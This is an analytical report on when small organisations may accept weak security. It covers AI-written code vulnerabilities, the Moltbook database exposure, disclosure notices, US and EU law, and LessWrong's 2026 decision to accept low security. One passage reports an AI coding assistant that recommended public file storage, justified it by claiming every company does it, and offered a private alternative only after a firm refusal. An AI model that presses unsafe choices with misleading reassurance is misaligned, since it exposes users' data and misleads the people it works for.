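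Most of the work is writing the tests. Once they exist, the team can release its own features through the same system. In DORA's 2022 survey, respondents who made above-average use of four practices, including automatic testing and keeping software always ready to release, reported 3.8 times higher organizational performance than those who didn't use them. But DORA also found that teams that kept their software always ready to release seemed to spend more time on rework and unplanned work.

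In DORA's 2021 survey of 1,200 professionals, the best-performing teams were twice as likely to have integrated security into development, according to Security Boulevard's *State of DevOps 2021* (2021). The CD Foundation (2021) reports that teams that successfully moved security work earlier in development were 1.6 times more likely to meet or exceed their goals. *Accelerate State of DevOps 2021* (Villalba, Irvine and Stanke, 2021) describes the link as a correlation.

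A well-run team with enough money might have both good security and fast delivery without either causing the other, and the respondents were describing their own organizations. Still, the surveys are evidence against the view that security always slows teams down. If it slowed them a lot, the fastest teams should have less of it. But the surveys cover how teams build software, so they provide little evidence about whether limits on access slow down a ten-person nonprofit.

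### Collect less and delete sooner

The cheapest protection is to keep less data. Passkeys and patching make a break-in less likely, and least privilege limits how far an intruder gets. Deleting data reduces the damage even if all of those fail, for example when an attacker exploits a zero-day that has no patch yet.

Suppose the nonprofit's readers have sent about the same number of private messages each year for six years. If the engineer deletes everything older than a year, a thief gets a sixth of the messages that were there before. An extortionist who uses an AI model to look for secrets also has fewer messages to search. The engineer has to delete the old messages from the backups too, and an intruder who stays unnoticed can keep copying new ones.

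Deleting old messages can hurt users, who may value them, and people at LessWrong disagreed about whether to do it. Not collecting data in the first place is much easier. A signup form that asks for a birthday, a phone number and an employer gives the team three things to protect that it may never use.

A small team can let specialists protect some of its data. A payment company can collect card numbers on its own page, so they never reach the team's server. Users can log in through a large provider or a link sent by email, so the team stores no passwords. Most people reuse passwords, so a list stolen from a small forum can open their accounts elsewhere. The team does come to depend on the specialist, whose outage could lock everyone out, but a large login provider almost certainly defends passwords better than one busy engineer.

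### What Moltbook left out

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, became famous within days of its launch in January 2026. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, had "vibe-coded" it, meaning that an AI wrote the software from descriptions of what it should do. "I didn't write one line of code," he posted, as quoted in Business Insider's *Researchers hacked Moltbook's database in under 3 minutes* (2026).

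The site kept its data with Supabase, a company that hosts databases. Websites that use Supabase normally include a public key that any visitor can see. This is safe if the owner has turned on row-level security, a set of rules about which rows of a table each user may read or change. Without those rules, any visitor can use the key to access all the data.

Moltbook hadn't turned these protections on. Wiz, a security company, reports in *Hacking Moltbook* that its researchers were simply browsing the site. They found that anyone could read 1.5 million access tokens, which are like passwords for the agents, and 35,000 email addresses. About 29,600 email addresses belonged to people who had signed up for early access to a product Moltbook hadn't yet launched. The researchers could also edit other people's posts and read 4,060 private conversations. Some of those conversations contained users'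 keys for OpenAI's services, so accounts outside Moltbook were at risk too.

Moltbook's repair took just over three hours, from Wiz's first contact at 21:48 on January 31 to the final fix by 01:00. Tech Newsday's *Moltbook backend misconfiguration allowed takeover of AI agents* reports that Jamieson O'Reilly, a researcher who found the same flaw independently, thought two database commands would have fixed it. That may be slightly optimistic, since Wiz kept finding more exposed tables and the repair took several rounds.

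The protection was also hard to miss. In an early January post, Supabase (2026) said it already turned on row-level security for tables created through its dashboard. It put warning labels on unprotected tables and emailed project owners about them. An assistant in the dashboard could write the rules. Tables created with other tools, which AI coding agents often use, didn't get the protection automatically.

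Moltbook left its database open through neglect, not as a trade for speed. Schlicht chose to let an AI write everything, but that was a choice about how to build the site, and accounts of the incident describe the open database as a misconfiguration. Turning on the rules would have delayed the launch by a few hours at most, and nobody at the time said they had skipped them to save time. The team closed the hole the same night Wiz reported it, which is hard to explain if they had left it open for a reason.

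In April, Supabase (2026) announced that it would change its default so that new tables stay closed to its public interface until a developer opens them. It explained that people used to review each database change, but AI agents now create many tables that nobody checks.

### Flaws in AI-written code

Small teams increasingly build software as Moltbook did, and several studies have measured how often the result is insecure. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) gave six leading AI models 450 programming tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. The instructions described what the code should do without mentioning security. Hidden tests checked whether the code worked and whether an attack on it succeeded.

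The models produced working code in 74% to 91% of tasks. The best, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure in 25.1%, so roughly 70% of its working code was vulnerable. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) found a similar share, more than 70%, in an earlier benchmark. Wu and colleagues chose difficult cases in which a programmer had already made a security mistake, so the vulnerable share of ordinary code is probably lower.

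The models did best on flaws that careful programmers avoid out of habit, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, and worst when the code needed a rule that nobody had stated. They succeeded on only 0.7% of tasks that required withholding private information and 18.3% of those that required controlling who may do what. Moltbook lacked the same sort of rule.

Asking an AI model for secure code helps and has little downside. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence requesting secure code, the share of tasks with code that both worked and was secure rose by 15 to 21 points for three of the four models they retested. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it rose from about 25% to 46%, while the share of working code fell by only 1.5 points. The fourth model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, hardly improved.

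Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, tested a longer instruction on complete web applications. Two AI coding tools each built 100 applications twice, once with an added paragraph of specific security requirements and once without. Automated scanners reported about a third fewer problems with the paragraph, and the number of serious problems in the code that the tools wrote themselves fell by nearly half. The typical build time rose from 180 to 350 seconds with one tool and from 129 to 168 seconds with the other.

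The paragraph also roughly doubled the number of outside packages that the applications relied on, partly because the tools added login systems to applications that had no users. Known flaws in those packages raised the total number of serious warnings. A team that asks for security this way therefore also needs automatic patching. The scanners also report problems that nobody could exploit, and Andročec didn't check which warnings were real.

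Prompting an AI to write secure code doesn't guarantee that it will. In *The VibeSec Reckoning*, Koul, Moss and colleagues (2026) describe an AI-built video tool that their team worked on at Thoughtworks, a software consultancy. The AI recommended making the tool's file storage public and, when someone objected, answered that every company does it. It offered a private alternative only after a firm refusal. Koul and colleagues recommend automated checks that block unsafe code regardless of what the AI was told.

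A second model may be an easy substitute for a team with no time to build those checks. In Wu and colleagues' tests, at least one of the six models wrote working, secure code for 44% of the tasks, compared with 25.1% for the best single model. They infer that one model reviewing another's work would catch more, though they didn't test this. A person should still check the rules on private data, where all six models were weakest. One way is to create two accounts on the site, log in to one and try to read the other's messages, then log out and try again.

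## What does an organization owe the people whose data it protects weakly?

The hypothetical nonprofit gained four weeks for its dataset by leaving its systems on one server, while its 6,000 readers took on most of the risk and gained little. Accepting weak security like this can make sense for the organization and still wrong the people who carry the risk. Even if the staff include the readers' losses in their calculation, they aren't entitled to risk other people's secrets.

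An average loss also doesn't show who would suffer. Suppose a leak would cost 60 readers $5,000 each, through a lost job or a payment to an extortionist, and cost the others nothing. The average loss is $50 per reader, or $5 a year if the annual chance of a breach is 10%, and most people would accept such a small risk for a site they like. But for each of the 60, the expected loss is $500 a year. The staff can't identify the 60 without reading everybody's messages, though many of the 60 could work out that they are at risk because they remember what they wrote.

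The staff have a reasonable defense. People impose small risks on each other all the time, for example by driving, and if every forum had to be as secure as a bank, many would close. This defense works best when the people who bear the risk also get the benefit. It would be fairly strong if the engineer had spent the four weeks improving the site. It is weaker here because the dataset went to a funder, and many readers will never use it.

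### What to put in an honest notice

An honest notice gives people the facts that would change what they share. The nonprofit's could look like this:

| What readers need to know | What the nonprofit could write |
|---|---|
| What it stores | Your email address, your posts, and the private messages you sent or received in the past year. We store no payment details. |
| Who can read it | Our engineer and our director can read any private message. |
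| What it does not protect | Anyone who breaks into the website can probably copy every address and message. We might not notice for weeks. |
| What it expects an attacker to do | We think the chance of a break-in this year is about one in ten. Most intruders would post spam, but one might publish messages or threaten you with publication. |
| What to keep elsewhere | Don't write anything here that you couldn't bear to see in public. Don't reuse a password from another site. |
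| Whether readers can delete | You can delete any message or your whole account. Copies leave our backups within 30 days. The person you wrote to may have kept a copy. |

The one-in-ten figure is a guess, but it is more informative than "may". The notice also needs a date, and the team should rewrite it whenever they renew or change their decision to accept weak security.

EU law will soon require something similar from companies that make digital products. Under Annex II of the Cyber Resilience Act, reproduced by Springlex (2024), makers must tell users about any known or foreseeable circumstance "which may lead to significant cybersecurity risks". They must also give the date when security updates will end.

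Most organizations describe their security to the public only in vague terms. Wyndham, a hotel company, told its customers that it protected their information with "industry standard practices". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that Wyndham's hotels stored card details in readable text, and that at least one hotel's system used "micros" as both user name and password. According to the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), hackers got in three times in 2008 and 2009. The FTC says they took the card details of more than 619,000 people, leading to at least $10.6 million in fraud.

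Wyndham also conceded in its policy that "guaranteed security" doesn't exist. That is as true of a bank as of a company with an unpatched server, so it doesn't help customers tell strong security from weak. The web-hosting company GoDaddy advertised "award-winning security" while, according to the FTC, it didn't use multi-factor authentication or monitor for threats.

Vague wording has the advantage of being short. Krog, Hvass and colleagues (2026), in *Security by Design Principles for AI Startups*, think startups must tell customers about security pitfalls, but warn that too much information overwhelms people and too little makes them suspicious. They recommend using a familiar format, such as a card modeled on a nutrition label, and testing it on users. The advice comes from a business article about trust in AI, so it may not carry over to admissions of weak security. The nonprofit could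 put one sentence above the box where readers write private messages and link it to the full notice.

### People a notice doesn't reach

A warning about weak security helps people most when they read it before sharing anything and can easily go elsewhere. A new reader who sees the warning above the message box and types a secret anyway has accepted the risk much as the director did. Many other people don't see a warning before they share something, or have no easy alternative.

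Readers who joined earlier wrote their messages under the assumptions they had at the time, but they can still delete those messages if they hear about the risk. The team should email them directly a month or two before it relaxes any protection. Some will have changed their address or forgotten the site, so the team shouldn't treat silence as consent. Deleting old messages by default would protect these readers.

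Some people mentioned in the messages have never visited the site. If one reader tells another about a colleague's illness, the colleague won't see a notice on the site and can't delete the message. Only the team can protect the colleague, by keeping less data or securing it better.

Even regular users may not read a notice. If one in twenty of 6,000 users did, 5,700 would not know about the risk. The judges in the Wyndham case cited James Nehf's argument that consumers may care about privacy and still be unable to consider it when they pay by card. A person booking a hotel can compare prices and locations but has no practical way to compare data security.

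Others have read the notice but have no alternative. The pupils at schools hit by the printer campaign didn't choose the schools' software. A researcher who must apply for a grant through a foundation's website can't refuse its terms and still apply. Forum readers can leave more easily, although the people they want to talk to may all be there.

Asking users to protect themselves also takes up their time. If all 6,000 readers spent ten minutes going through their messages, they would spend 1,000 hours, or 25 working weeks, to save the engineer four weeks of work. If only 300 of them had anything sensitive to remove, those 300 would need 50 hours. A notice is therefore a reasonable substitute for protection when few users have much to lose and those few are likely to see it. A clinic or a support group for abuse victims would not meet those conditions.

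If a team is too embarrassed to publish the notice, it should probably reconsider the decision the notice describes. A director who doesn't want readers to know that a thief could copy every message presumably expects them to object.

### American law: deception and unfairness

The FTC enforces a law against "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and it can bring either charge without the other. Leslie Fair, an FTC lawyer, explains in an outline of the law that an advertisement is deceptive if a misrepresentation or omission in it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the deception harmed anyone. Because omissions count, a site that invites people to send "private" messages without mentioning how exposed those messages are might be open to this charge.

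A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that outweighs any benefits to consumers or competition. Since likely injury is enough, the FTC doesn't have to wait for a breach.

Wyndham argued that a business doesn't treat its customers unfairly when it is itself a victim of criminals. The US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit rejected this, because a company can be liable for harm it could foresee even if a criminal did the damage. The judges found it especially implausible that the second and third break-ins were unforeseeable. Wyndham also warned that the FTC might next sue supermarkets for being sloppy about sweeping up banana peels. The judges replied that a supermarket should hardly be immune if 619,000 customers had fallen on its peels. They were deciding whether the case could go ahead, so they took the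 FTC's allegations as true and didn't rule on what Wyndham had done.

If an organization's notice is honest about its security, what it owes its users depends mostly on whether they could have avoided the injury. The FTC argued that Wyndham's customers couldn't have protected themselves by booking another hotel, because the company's policy had misled them. The judges found this plausible, but in a footnote they left open whether customers could have avoided the harm if there had been no misleading policy. The Electronic Transactions Association, a trade group, argued in its brief that consumers could reasonably have avoided any injury from the breach.

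The FTC charged GoDaddy's weak security as a violation separate from the company's claims about that security. The FTC's *GoDaddy Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2025) lists three counts: unfairly failing to use reasonable security, deceptively claiming to use it, and deceptively claiming to follow an international privacy agreement. The alleged failures included not managing software updates, not separating parts of the network, and not assessing the risks to its hosting service. Break-ins harmed GoDaddy's customers and put visitors to their websites at risk, and many of those visitors would never have seen GoDaddy's claims. GoDaddy settled under a 20-year order that requires an outside assessment of its security every two years.

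The FTC accused both companies of making false claims, so neither case shows what happens to an organization that openly admits its weakness. An honest notice would be a good answer to the deception charge. It would answer the unfairness charge only for users who had read it and could have switched to another service, not for people who joined earlier or appear in someone else's messages.

The remaining test counts only benefits to consumers or competition. Four weeks saved for the team's own purposes would count only if users gained from them, for example through a free service. An organization would struggle to show that its users gained anything from a password like "micros", which takes a minute to change. Baseline protections are therefore also the hardest to justify skipping.

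Legally, a written risk acceptance helps an organization by showing that it assessed its risks, which GoDaddy allegedly didn't do, but hurts it by proving that it foresaw the harm. The FTC judged GoDaddy's practices against its size and complexity, so a ten-person company probably wouldn't have to match a large one's security.

The FTC's powers under this law generally don't extend to genuine nonprofits. The hypothetical nonprofit might therefore avoid both charges, although state law may still apply. The exemption wouldn't make its readers any safer, so it has little bearing on what the team owes them.

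### European law: security appropriate to the risk

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to nonprofits as well as companies, and to organizations outside the EU that offer services to people in it. Under Article 32, quoted in GDPR.eu's *Art. 32 GDPR Security of processing*, an organization must provide "a level of security appropriate to the risk". It must consider current technology, the cost of protection, the nature and purpose of what it does with the data, and the likelihood and severity of the risk to people's rights and freedoms.

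The relevant risk is to the people whose data an organization holds, so it can't justify weak security just by showing that a breach would do the organization itself little harm. Warning people is also not one of the factors that can lower the standard. If the nonprofit's security is inadequate for 6,000 people's private messages, telling them so plainly doesn't make it adequate.

Still, Article 32 allows some risk acceptance. Hamburg's data protection authority notes in *Abdingbarkeit von TOMs (Art. 32 DSGVO)* that the article prescribes no particular level of protection. *Recital 83*, reproduced by The DPO Centre from the regulation's preamble, lists cost as a factor to weigh against the risks and the nature of the data. The nonprofit could argue that four weeks of its only engineer's time is too much to spend protecting email addresses and ordinary conversation. That argument would be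 weaker if readers discussed their health in the messages, and it wouldn't excuse the team from measures that take an afternoon.

The Cyber Resilience Act is stricter about products. Its Annex I, reproduced by cyberresilienceact.eu, requires makers to sell products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". Makers must also warn users, but a warning doesn't allow them to sell a product with such a vulnerability. According to Brombach's *CRA Reporting* (2026), the Act applies in full from December 2027.

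### Reporting breaches and exploited flaws

Since September 11, 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers to report flaws in their products that attackers are using, as well as severe security incidents. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) lists baby monitors, smartwatches, apps and computer programs as examples of what the Act covers. It generally doesn't cover a website on its own. The table compares the Act's reporting duties with the GDPR's, which do apply to websites.

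| | GDPR | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Organizations that control personal data | Makers of digital products sold in the EU |
| What they report | Breaches of personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Flaws that attackers are using, and severe incidents |
| First deadline after learning of it | 72 hours | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for details |
| Final report | No fixed date | 14 days after a fix is available for a flaw; one month after the detailed report for an incident |
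| Whom else they must tell | The people affected, if the risk to them is high | Affected users and, where appropriate, all users |

Maintainers of open-source software have lighter duties. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, explains that organizations acting as stewards of such software must report only to the extent that they are involved in developing the products.

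Officials can step in when an organization keeps quiet. Under the GDPR, a data protection authority can order an organization to tell the people affected by a breach (EduVerse, *Security of processing and breach notification*). Under the Cyber Resilience Act, national security response teams may inform users themselves if a product's maker doesn't do so in time (EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database).

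On October 21, 2026, EU governments agreed on a position on changing the GDPR, which the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026), the position would lengthen deadlines and change which breaches organizations must report. But White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations can't start until the European Parliament has its own position. The current 72-hour deadline for reporting breaches applies until a new law passes.

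Every US state has its own law on telling people about data breaches. These laws mostly cover data such as Social Security numbers and bank details, so a thief could often copy private messages without triggering them. The nonprofit should promise to tell its readers about any theft of messages, even if no law requires it.

All these deadlines start when the organization learns of the breach. The FTC alleged that Wyndham didn't know about the second break-in for two months, until customers complained of fraudulent charges. A ten-person team might reasonably postpone monitoring, but that also delays when it can warn anyone. This is why the sample notice says the staff might not detect a breach for weeks.

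### Does admitting weakness invite attack?

A privacy notice that admits weak security makes little difference to attackers who scan the whole internet for old software, because they don't read notices. A targeted attacker is more likely to care, since an admission like "we hold sensitive messages and defend them badly" would point to a victim worth the effort. AI can quickly search thousands of notices for such admissions.

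A team can make its warning less useful to attackers by describing the consequences of a break-in and leaving out how one could happen. Readers need to know that an intruder could copy their messages, but not the name of the outdated plug-in. Similarly, the Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to tell users about the risk and how to reduce it, while officials share details of flaws that have no fix yet only with those who need to know. Some honest statements may even deter attackers. For example, the nonprofit can say that it stores no payment details and keeps messages for only a year.

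A notice can reduce expected harm even if it attracts some attackers. Suppose it raises the nonprofit's yearly breach probability from 10% to 11% but leads readers to delete a quarter of the messages that could hurt them. The readers' expected loss falls by about 17%, and they would be worse off only if the breach probability rose above about 13%. If nobody deleted anything, the notice would increase their expected loss, so a team should make deletion easy before publishing one.

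An organization that counts only its own losses would rather not tell readers that its security is weak. Disclosure raises the probability of a breach, and with it the expected cleanup work for staff, while the benefit of the deleted messages goes to the readers.

### Do users punish honesty?

Users may also leave an organization that admits its security is weak for one that has the same weaknesses but reassures them. If enough of them did, organizations would stop publishing honest notices, and users would know even less about the risks.

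There is little evidence on how people respond when an organization admits that its security is weak. Krog and colleagues interviewed the founders of Hipako, a startup that uses AI to automate compliance work. One founder said "No one pays you for having the best secure product", which suggests that such an admission might do little harm. But Hipako's clients did worry about security, sometimes inconsistently. They asked whether the big AI companies could see their data, although many already stored that data with the same companies. When choosing a supplier, the founder found Google easier to explain to clients than Supabase.

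These clients seem to have judged security by how familiar a company's name was, which would favor a large company with a vague policy over a small team with a precise one. But this is one startup's account of its business customers. Forum readers may be more forgiving, since they pay nothing and come for the other readers.

The law only partly protects honest organizations from this competition. The FTC can pursue false claims, but it has to learn about them first, and a small site with a slogan and no known breach is unlikely to attract its attention. LessWrong has said publicly that it chose weak security, which is unusual, and nothing requires a similar forum to do the same. By contrast, all makers of digital products will have to tell users about significant known risks from December 2027, so a frank warning will no longer single out the company that gives it.

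## Was LessWrong right to accept low security?

A small team at the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure runs LessWrong, an online forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release and gave it to only about 50 organizations. It had found thousands of software flaws, one of them 27 years old. The next day, a LessWrong administrator who writes as RobertM warned the forum's users in *Do not be surprised if LessWrong gets hacked* (2026).

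RobertM compared the team to an early-stage startup. The team makes many choices that favor speed over security, which a larger organization would make differently. It treats some data as "private in a social sense" but doesn't see storing secrets safely as its job. He roughly endorsed these choices, though not every one, and noted that he is a software engineer, not a security professional.

He then listed 21 kinds of data that a breach could expose and said there were probably others. They include email addresses, private messages, unpublished drafts, deleted comments, votes, the pages each user has visited, and conversations with the site's AI chat features. The site stores passwords only in hashed form, meaning scrambled so that a thief has to guess them, and holds no card numbers. RobertM asked users not to put highly sensitive information in drafts or messages, and to immediately replace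 any password or cryptocurrency or AI key they had ever stored there.

Users generally can't delete their data. RobertM estimated that supporting full deletion, including from backups, would take many engineer-months and make many features hard to maintain. The team might delete a long-standing user's messages on request, after giving the other people in the conversation time to save them. The team had no immediate plans to change anything, though a dedicated code audit might become worthwhile if it became cheap enough. The post still said this in July, and by early December nobody had publicly reported a breach of LessWrong since the post appeared.

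### The stolen cloud key

LessWrong had already been attacked in 2024, when somebody used an old access key to the team's Amazon cloud account to generate millions of tokens from Claude models at LessWrong's expense. AI was cheap even then, so the theft puzzled some users. One explanation, from Krebs on Security (2024), is that criminals were using stolen cloud credentials to run and resell sexual chat services, some of which involved child abuse. Operators who used their own accounts would risk losing them and being traced through them.

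The team didn't know how the key had leaked. Most of the ways an attacker could have found it would also have revealed the database password, so the attacker may have been able to copy every private message. The team thought this probably hadn't happened, because the theft looked like part of a large automated campaign, and people who run those rarely search one victim's files by hand. The database also held other AI keys that were easy to find, and nobody seemed to have used them.

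The argument from automation is weaker than the argument from the unused keys. The logs showed commands that failed because of mistakes and then worked when somebody retried them after a delay. The team concluded that the attacker's setup was still under development, so a person was probably paying attention to what it did. But the keys would also have gone unused if a thief had copied the database and never opened it.

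Thieves now look for AI keys deliberately. In September, the security blog rud.is (2026) described a program that attacked decoy credentials while posing as the web crawler for Grok, xAI's chatbot. The program searched for the files where programmers' tools keep keys for Claude and OpenAI's models, and tried the decoy's Amazon credentials on an AI model ten seconds after they were created. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, lost an AI key to attackers in March. An intruder who reached LessWrong's database today would probably search it for keys, as RobertM expects.

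### The argument and the evidence

RobertM's case for leaving things as they are rests on four premises:

1. Criminals who attack at scale have little use for the data LessWrong holds.
2. They scan stolen data for credentials and don't read individual messages.
3. Most stolen datasets never circulate freely, so a person with a grudge is unlikely to get hold of the messages.
4. The team's time is better spent on the site than on reducing the remaining risk.

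Having little to steal doesn't keep intruders out. Fanlore, a wiki about fan culture, is a close comparison to LessWrong because a nonprofit runs it for a community of volunteers. According to *Fanlore Data Breach*, a page on the breach-lookup site Have I Been Pwned, the nonprofit discovered in August 2026 that somebody had accessed 145,000 email addresses with usernames and hashed passwords. Criminals can also profit from a hobby site's accounts. AO3, a fan fiction archive run by the same nonprofit, describes thieves selling its users' accounts to people who thought the sale was legitimate. Some buyers then deleted the original owner's stories, which the staff can't restore.

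Still, a thief wouldn't earn much from any of this, and RobertM's first premise is mostly right about criminals who want money. A new LessWrong account is worth nothing, though somebody could use an account with ten years of reputation to help impersonate its owner.

The premise that nobody will read the messages fits what the team saw in 2024, but it is becoming less reliable because AI can now search stolen mail for secrets cheaply. RobertM acknowledges the danger elsewhere in the same post, where he writes that large-scale blackmail wouldn't be terribly shocking and that attackers can now personalize threats automatically. He presents this as a danger to people in general and doesn't apply it to LessWrong's own archive of messages.

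RobertM thinks that probably well under half of stolen datasets end up circulating publicly, but admits that good numbers are hard to find. ThaiCERT's *Hackers Leak 2.3 Million WIRED Records* describes the release of data about WIRED's users, and TechRepublic's *Substack Breach May Have Leaked Nearly 700,000 User Details Online* (2026) reports that records taken from Substack later appeared online. These recent cases are compatible with RobertM's estimate, but they can't show how common publication is, because thefts seldom make the news when the data isn't published.

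He is less convincing when he argues that published datasets tend to become unavailable because storing and hosting terabytes is expensive. Somebody could publish LessWrong's private messages without the rest of the database, and a million messages of 1,000 characters each would fit in about one gigabyte. Small files can also last a long time. Have I Been Pwned's *YouHack Data Breach* describes a Russian-language hacking forum whose members' data was breached in 2013 and later reappeared in a larger collection.

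Private messages do sometimes get published. In December 2026 a rival forum published the database of BreachForums, a forum for hackers, including its private messages. Have I Been Pwned's *BreachForums (2026) Data Breach* counts 711,000 email addresses, some of which belonged to people who only appeared in other people's posts or messages. A forum for criminals has enemies who are willing to break the law, so this is little evidence of how likely the same thing is at LessWrong. The delay before publication is more relevant. Paganini (2026), in *BreachForums leak was copied on handover day in August*, relays a finding that somebody copied the data on August 11, the day a new administrator took over, almost four months before the public saw it. Substack's intruders also went undetected for months, so the absence of news about a LessWrong breach is only weak evidence that nobody has its data.

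RobertM thinks an attack by somebody with a grudge is unlikely, since most people with grudges don't commit crimes over them. That is true, but one exception is enough to cause a breach. According to ThaiCERT, the WIRED hacker claimed to have released the data because the publisher had ignored months of warnings about its security. LessWrong has told people that it probably won't answer unsolicited reports of flaws if it can't easily verify them. A small team has to limit the time it spends on false alarms, especially now that AI can write them, but some of the people it ignores will have found a real flaw.

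The decision depends on the claim that speed matters more, but that claim has the least support. RobertM doesn't say what the team would have to give up for better security, except in the case of deletion. The startup comparison also fits badly, because LessWrong isn't a young company that may soon close. Its public archive includes comments from 2010, and its users expect the site to last.

One point in the team's favor is that the people who bear the risk also get new features sooner, unlike the readers of the hypothetical nonprofit.

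### Should old messages stay on the server?

In the comments on RobertM's post, the pseudonymous writer Gwern called the decision too complacent. Gwern proposed emailing users copies of their private messages, then deleting all messages from before 2026 a month later. From then on, the site would delete conversations after a year of inactivity.

Gwern argues that a leak can't be undone and that many LessWrong users have gone on to important positions. Hostile readers can make even innocent private messages look bad, as happened with the emails of climate researchers at the University of East Anglia and of Hillary Clinton. A leak can also make forgeries believable. Gwern noticed that many of the "Epstein emails" spreading on social media were fake, and that people believed them because a real leak had occurred.

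A member of the LessWrong team replied that they would be very sad to return to a site after a year or two and find their messages gone. They expect online services to keep their data and avoid those that don't. Gwern pointed out that the plan included sending everyone a copy. The team member had missed that and agreed that it reduced the plan's downsides, but still found the plan too annoying. They also put the probability of anyone broadcasting users' messages to the world below 5% in almost any future they could foresee.

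Gwern asked how the figure could be so low when thieves had already used LessWrong's cloud account to run AI models, and when blackmail, cryptocurrency and politics gave attackers further motives. The team member explained that the figure covered only publication of the messages, not every kind of break-in. In the team member's view, thieves would want the credentials inside the messages, but publishing everything would be legally risky and the contents aren't "that juicy".

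The two probabilities are connected, however. If 40% of stolen databases are published, a 5% chance of publication implies at most a 12.5% chance that somebody steals LessWrong's database. If 20% are published, the limit is 25%. Those limits are fairly low for a site whose administrator has just told users not to be surprised by a hack, and the estimate has no stated time period. The 5% could still be right if LessWrong's messages are less likely to be published than most stolen data, which is plausible. But it would then depend on attackers continuing to find the messages dull, which is hard to predict when AI can read them for the attackers.

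Even if the 5% estimate is right, it doesn't show whether the site should keep old messages. Suppose 10,000 people have old messages on the site and publication would cost 100 of them $5,000 each. At 5%, the expected loss is $25,000, or $2.50 per person. If the average user would pay more than $2.50 to keep old messages on the site, keeping them is better for users as a whole, although each of the 100 faces an expected loss of $250. If everyone already has a copy by email, $2.50 seems a lot to pay for another on the server.

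Emailing the copies creates its own risk, because some recipients' email accounts will be broken into. Gwern answers that the big email providers have much better security than LessWrong. The copies would also be spread over thousands of accounts, and a thief would have to break into each one to get what a single break-in at LessWrong would provide.

Another commenter thought that people would stop caring about leaks if there were enough of them. Gwern replied that leaked messages would remain useful as a weapon. The commenter conceded that people would still care somewhat, but expected each leak to attract less attention if there were many. This might reduce the average user's embarrassment, but it would help much less if an employer, a spouse or a blackmailer read the messages.

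Somebody then suggested, as a compromise, carrying out Gwern's plan quickly if private messages began to leak from other platforms. The team member thought something like that seemed "pretty reasonable". A serious weakness of this trigger is that LessWrong could be among the first to be hit. The plan also gives users a month's notice, during which the messages would stay on the server. Even so, the BreachForums leak is the kind of event the compromise was about. One leak from a criminal forum may not be enough to trigger the plan, but the team should decide what would be.

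### Deletion requests

Another commenter objected to the refusal to let users delete their data and asked the team to follow the GDPR. They said the team had already added code for deleting a user's data to the site's software, although users had no button for it. They also said the GDPR wouldn't require the team to remove data from every backup at once, since old backups could expire. Where deleting a record would break something, the team could keep the record and remove the personal details. If that is right, a useful form of deletion would take much less work than the many engineer-months RobertM estimated for removing everything.

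RobertM said that deletion requests often burden other people, and several commenters agreed. One wanted to be able to search their past conversations. Another had saved 63 links to LessWrong pages, including one to a comment from 2010, and still used them. Deleting published writing breaks links like these, and outside archives would often keep a copy anyway.

These are good reasons to keep public posts, but they have little to do with most of the private data. Nobody links to a record of which pages a user visited, and nobody else relies on a user's deleted comments or unshared drafts. The site needs some of this data, for instance to show users which posts they have read, so the team couldn't delete all of it. But it could still ask how much of the data older than a year it needs to keep.

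Private messages fall in between, because they belong to two people who may disagree. If one wants a conversation deleted and the other wants to keep it, LessWrong could email the second person a copy before deleting it, which gives both most of what they want. The team already does roughly this when it agrees to delete a long-standing user's messages. It therefore seems able to delete messages, so the many engineer-months RobertM mentioned are not an argument against Gwern's plan.

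Techlore, a small publisher, tried part of such a plan when it closed its forum. It made the forum read-only, gave members until June 1, 2026 to export their data, and said it would then delete all of it. Because the forum was closing, Techlore didn't need to keep anything working afterwards. LessWrong could also encrypt messages end to end, so that only the sender and recipient could read them and a thief who copied the database would get unreadable text. Discourse, whose software runs many online forums, has a plug-in for this, but LessWrong runs its own software, so the team would have to build the feature itself. A user who lost their key could lose their messages, and encryption would protect old messages only if the team also removed the unencrypted versions.

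### Attackers who aren't after money

RobertM's claim that LessWrong is not a valuable target concerns criminals who attack at scale. One commenter pointed out that a large share of AI researchers use the site, and their drafts and messages could be very valuable to someone interested in AI or to a hostile AI system. Others named people who organize politically against AI development and employees who share non-public information about AI companies. RobertM's argument about criminals' habits doesn't cover an attacker who wants to know what one particular researcher wrote.

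RobertM partly conceded this. He addressed his advice about the wider situation to people without access to highly sensitive corporate secrets, and noted in a footnote that this left out many likely readers, including employees of AI labs. He didn't change his assessment of LessWrong as a target. The most useful advice for the readers he left out came from a commenter who suggested moving sensitive conversations to Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

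LessWrong's source code is public, which helps attackers as well as defenders. A commenter who had worked in information security doubted that anyone could simply point Mythos at a website and have it break in, because the model's strength was reading source code. When others pointed out that LessWrong's code is public, the commenter conceded that this made finding flaws much easier. The commenter also recommended protections unrelated to Mythos, such as a waiting period for new software packages and storing keys where an intruder on a programmer's laptop can't reach them.

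The team was already searching its own code. RobertM had written that a dedicated audit wasn't yet worth its cost, but a team member said in the comments that they had used the latest AI models to look for flaws and had found some. Another commenter asked about Nicholas Carlini's method, in which an AI model examines each file of a program for flaws and then checks its own reports. The team answered that it was doing something similar, limited by how much AI use it could afford. So "no immediate plans to change anything" understated the team's efforts. Because the code is public, an attacker with a good model can run the same search without accessing the site.

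### How the decision compares with a sound acceptance

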